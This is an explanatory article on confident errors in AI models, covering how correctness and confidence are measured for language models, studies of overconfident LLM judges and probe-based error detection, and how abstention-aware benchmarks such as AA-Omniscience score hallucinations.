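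A description can pass this check and still name the wrong cause. Konforti and colleagues found that their model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water in Waterbirds, even though water backgrounds are the standard explanation for why models mistake land birds for water birds. In one group of errors, the model had misidentified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Darkness in photographs could likewise be a proxy for an old camera or nocturnal animals. Brightening some of the misclassified photographs, and darkening some that the model gets right, would show whether the predictions depend on the darkness itself.

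## Confident errors in language models

A classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so its prediction is right if it matches the true label, and softmax supplies a confidence score. A language model that writes free-form answers has no equally simple test of correctness and no ready-made confidence score for each answer. To sort its answers into the three groups, evaluators must decide which wordings count as right and which number to use as confidence. Either decision can change an answer's group.

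### Deciding whether an answer is right

The simplest grader searches a model's answer for the exact words of a reference answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first graded trivia answers this way, but some right answers were marked wrong because they used a synonym or a slightly different form of a word. They then discarded an apparent error if it contained a synonym of the reference answer, shared more than half its words with it, or differed from it by only a letter or two. These and a few similar rules removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. The rules probably discarded some real errors too, but that is safer than counting right answers as errors when the aim is to prove that confident errors exist.

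Matching words doesn't work for a longer answer, which may contain ten claims, nine of them true. Human readers or another language model usually check such answers, and that model can make confident errors of its own.

### Choosing a confidence score

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model answers "New York" when asked which US state Princeton University is in. The right answer is New Jersey. Four common confidence scores might come out like this:

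| Score | How to get it | Invented value | Group at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | Take the probability of "New" | 0.97 | Confident error |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | 0.95 | Confident error |
| Agreement | Ask ten times and count the answers that mean "New York" | 0.6 | Uncertain |
| Probe | Train a small model to estimate from the internal activations whether the answer is right | 0.3 | Uncertain |

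The first-token probability is high because both likely answers begin with "New". The probability of the whole answer would be about 0.6, close to the agreement.

Whole-answer probability can also be too low. A model that always gives the right state may spread its probability over "New Jersey", "NJ" and "It's in New Jersey". Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping repeated answers that mean the same thing. If a share $p_i$ of the answers has meaning $i$, the entropy is

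$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.67 for six answers of "New York" and four of "New Jersey".

A token probability is the chance that a word comes next, so even a perfect measurement of it wouldn't show whether the resulting statement is true. A wrong word can be very likely because many people make the same mistake or because the prompt steers the model toward it.

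### Models that check other models' answers

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the confident errors of models that act as graders. They asked six models whether a text contained a given kind of hallucination. The five kinds were contradicting a known fact, inventing a fact, departing from a source text, contradicting itself, and ignoring an instruction. The 9,852 test cases came from six existing labeled data sets. Five of the graders were decision models such as Jev, which choose among described options and return a probability for each. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, is a general-purpose model that had to state its own probabilities.

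GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's decision model, the figure was 47%. Both made more errors in the highest confidence bin than in any other. For clef, a decision model from Cloudflare, only 10% of errors had such high scores. But the three models also differed in how often they were confident at all:

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | clef |
|---|---|---|---|
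| Share of decisions at 0.9 or above | 88% | 65% | 25% |
| Share of errors at 0.9 or above | 69% | 47% | 10% |
| Error rate, all decisions | 18% | 31% | 23% |
| Error rate, confident decisions | 14% | 23% | 9% |
| Error rate, uncertain decisions | 46% | 47% | 27% |

Most of the error rates are estimates calculated from the results for each data set. They show that most of Sol's errors are confident mainly because most of its decisions are. A reviewer who checked every decision with confidence below 0.9 would check 12% of Sol's decisions and catch 31% of its mistakes. For clef, the reviewer would check 75% of the decisions and catch 90% of the mistakes. Luna has the highest confident error rate of the three, although Sol's errors are more often confident.

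All three error rates are high for confident decisions with scores of at least 0.9. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.16 for Sol, 0.18 for Luna, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for the other four models. Liu and colleagues caution that Sol's stated probabilities are not fully comparable with the decision models' label probabilities.

### Which kinds of question produce overconfidence

Across the five decision models, overconfidence averaged 0.14 for ignored instructions and 0.13 for self-contradictions, about twice the 0.07 for contradicted facts and for departures from a source. Luna, however, was most overconfident on departures from a source, at 0.31. It flagged 70% of the faithful answers in that category as hallucinated, and it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

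Differences between data sets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the decision models, while differences between the models accounted for only 15%. Calibration on one kind of question is therefore a poor predictor of calibration on another.

The type of hallucination may not be the cause, though, because each type came from only one or two data sets. All six models were 12 to 18 percentage points better at recognising invented facts than contradicted ones in the HADTest data set, but there was no consistent difference in FAVABench. HADTest contains errors that a language model inserted on purpose, and its invented facts may be easy to spot.

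Liu and colleagues also examined which hallucinations the models missed. Perplexity's decision model, pplx, flagged 96% of the answers with three or more unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one. It caught 91% of the self-contradictions that a data set's makers had created by adding a sentence but only 32% of those created by replacing one. These figures cover both uncertain and confident decisions.

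Confidence was still useful for deciding when to consult another model. Liu and colleagues let the best decision model for each type of hallucination pass its least confident cases to the second best, which could pass some on to the third. This raised accuracy, averaged over hallucinated and sound texts, by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the two factual types and on departures from a source. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on ignored instructions and did not rise on self-contradictions, the two types with the most overconfidence.

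### Whether stated confidence collapses

A model's stated confidence is useless if it gives only extreme scores, whether or not it is right. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report this pattern in small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models worked through arithmetic problems in several steps and rated their confidence on a scale up to 10. Their scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and answers with the lowest score were wrong about as often as those with the highest. Goel and colleagues don't give the error rates or say how often the scores were extreme, so it is unclear how large a difference they could have missed.

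GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale but were still informative. Decisions it scored below 0.9 were wrong about three times as often as those it scored above 0.9. The collapse is clearly not universal, but the tasks were too different to tell whether Sol's size or the simpler yes-or-no question explains the difference.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

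A model may give a confident wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or despite being able to produce the right one. Simhi and colleagues looked for errors of the second sort with three checks:

1. Ask the question once in the ordinary way and five times with some randomness. Keep it only if the model consistently answers correctly.
2. Put a short text in front of the question and ask again. Keep the question if the answer is now wrong.
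3. Measure the certainty of the wrong answer. Keep the error if the certainty is above a threshold.

One of the added texts sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. Alice asks the questions, and Bob, the weaker student, only needs to pass.

The first check rules out complete ignorance, but it may accept some answers that the model doesn't give reliably. A model that gives the right answer 80% of the time would still get all five random attempts right about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$).

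Simhi and colleagues tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, all released in 2024, on two collections of trivia questions. They measured certainty by first-token probability, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain by these thresholds.

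An error can count as "certain" here at a probability well below 0.9. With the child's text, the threshold for the basic Mistral model was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of its errors exceeded it. In the version trained further to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold that suits a basic model may therefore be far too low after instruction training. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion.

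These are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Most models made over 1,000 such errors, counting both certain and uncertain ones, on at most 20,000 questions they could answer. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the model is certain of a fifth of those, about 1% of all answers are confident errors.

Role-play can't be the whole explanation for the model's confident errors. In the text about Alice and Bob, the model has to write what a mediocre student would say, and such a student would sometimes be wrong, so a high probability for a wrong answer might be a good prediction of Bob's reply. But the model also made confident errors on the text in the child's voice, which gives no such reason to expect mistakes.

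To check that the certain errors were not noise, Simhi and colleagues tested whether the same questions produced them under both texts. For Llama on one of the collections, using first-token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a certain error under either text did so under both. The overlap was about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Certain errors therefore recurred on the same questions more often than expected by chance. Perhaps some questions have a tempting wrong answer, which would make these errors more predictable than random slips and so easier to search for.

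The semantic-entropy results are harder to interpret. The formula in the paper gives every meaning equal weight, so, taken literally, it assigns higher uncertainty to a 90–10 split between two answers than to a 50–50 split. The main finding doesn't depend on these results, because the other two measures show the same pattern.

### Comparing the output with a probe

If a model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one, its internal activations may still contain the right one. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this with an artificial memory task. Each trial lists eight noun-action pairs, such as "pilot: repair", followed by 64 random tokens. The model must then name the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs change every trial, so the model can't rely on facts from its training.

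For each of 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, a probe was trained to read the right action from the model's activations, then tested on 200 new trials. Two models made too few mistakes to include. Across the other 14, the probes named the right action on an average of about 32% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed actions at random.

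Ravulapalli and colleagues then turned the probe into a confidence score for the model's answer:

$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -\,\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

If the probe reads "repair" with a confidence of 0.8 and the model answers "repair", the score is 0.8. If the model answers "paint", it is −0.8. They compared this score with simpler ones by AUROC, the measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

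| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement score against the model's own confidence | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Disagreement score against agreement among 16 samples | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Disagreement score against entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |
| Probe's confidence alone against the model's own confidence | +0.003 | −0.017 to 0.024 |

The model's own confidence is measured as the gap between its two highest logits. The comparison with entropy is inconclusive, which matters in practice because entropy can be computed from the output probabilities without a probe. The last comparison is also inconclusive. Even when a probe decodes the right action with high confidence, the model may not output it, so the useful information is whether the probe and the model agree.

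The gain over the model's own confidence also varied by model. It was 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B, which answered 26% of the trials correctly, and 0.025 for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 98% correctly. It was negative for three models. The result is therefore weak evidence about highly accurate models, whose rare confident errors are the hardest to find.

Goel and colleagues got a more discouraging result from a probe with a different purpose. They replaced one intermediate result in each arithmetic problem with a wrong number, then trained a probe to recognise the altered problems, which it did almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups. But when they used it to predict which alterations would change the model's answer from right to wrong, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

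That second test included few failures. The models solved at most 31% of the problems without the wrong number, so adding it could cause failures on at most 31%. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 86 problems, which would mean no more than 27 failures per model. The test could have missed a modest ability to predict these failures, although five results so close to 0.5 make a strong ability unlikely.

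The two studies are compatible because their probes detect different things. Goel and colleagues' probe detects that something in the input is wrong, as it is in every altered problem, whether or not the model recovers. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe reads a specific answer, which the researchers can compare with the one the model gives. Both methods need access to the model's activations, so customers who use a closed model over the internet can't apply them.

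### Tests that count declined answers

Language models can also decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that takes this into account. Artificial Analysis (2025), the benchmarking firm that runs the test, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The net score is the average on a scale from −100 to 100. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right.

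The outcomes resemble the three groups. Right answers correspond to confident correct predictions, wrong answers to confident errors, and declined questions to the uncertain group. If the invented classifier declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 0.9, its net score would be 78.4 − 1.6 = 76.8. Its hallucination rate would be 160 / 2,160 = 7.4%, compared with a confident error rate of 2%, because the hallucination rate's denominator excludes right answers and includes declined questions.

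But like AvU, this scoring favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5, so the classifier would score higher if it never declined to answer (92.4 − 7.6 = 84.8). A wrong answer would have to lose 9 points for the break-even point to be 0.9. So a wrong answer on this test may be a guess made with 0.55 confidence rather than a confident error.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. For two of them, the published figures are enough to work out the three groups, if partly right answers score 0:

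| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 7% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than any other model on the test, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but makes less than a quarter as many mistakes. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since Argon's net score is not among the top three, it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

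Fable's figures describe a combination of models because it passes some questions to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, it passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 led the test at the time because of its accuracy, not because of a low hallucination rate.

Net scores have risen quickly since November 2025, when the best was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so the comparison understates the improvement. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, but 86 models scored about the same on the public questions as on the private ones, so there is no sign that training on the public questions inflated the scores.

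The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 25%, or 10 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. If a new version answers 20 of the declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, the rate doubles to 50%, or 10 of 20, although the number of wrong answers is the same. The rate alone therefore can't show whether a model has become more reckless. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes Opus 5's 50% rate on the earlier version of the test to the model answering more often when uncertain. That may be right, but checking it would also require the number of wrong answers.

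The same problem affects scores by subject. Artificial Analysis breaks down the net score by six domains, including law and health, and by programming language within software engineering. A score of 0 in law could mean that a model got half the questions right and half wrong, or that it declined them all. Only the first model would have a blind spot, so a developer needs the counts of right, wrong and declined answers for each subject.

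Whether a model declines a question also depends on its instructions, and the user can't adjust the threshold afterwards, as they could with a confidence score. A prompt that encourages guessing may turn declined questions into wrong answers even if the model's abilities haven't changed. The test can't show how many right answers the model withheld, because nobody grades the answers it would have given. Asking for a best guess and a confidence score on every question, including those the model would otherwise decline, would provide the data for a proper three-way split.
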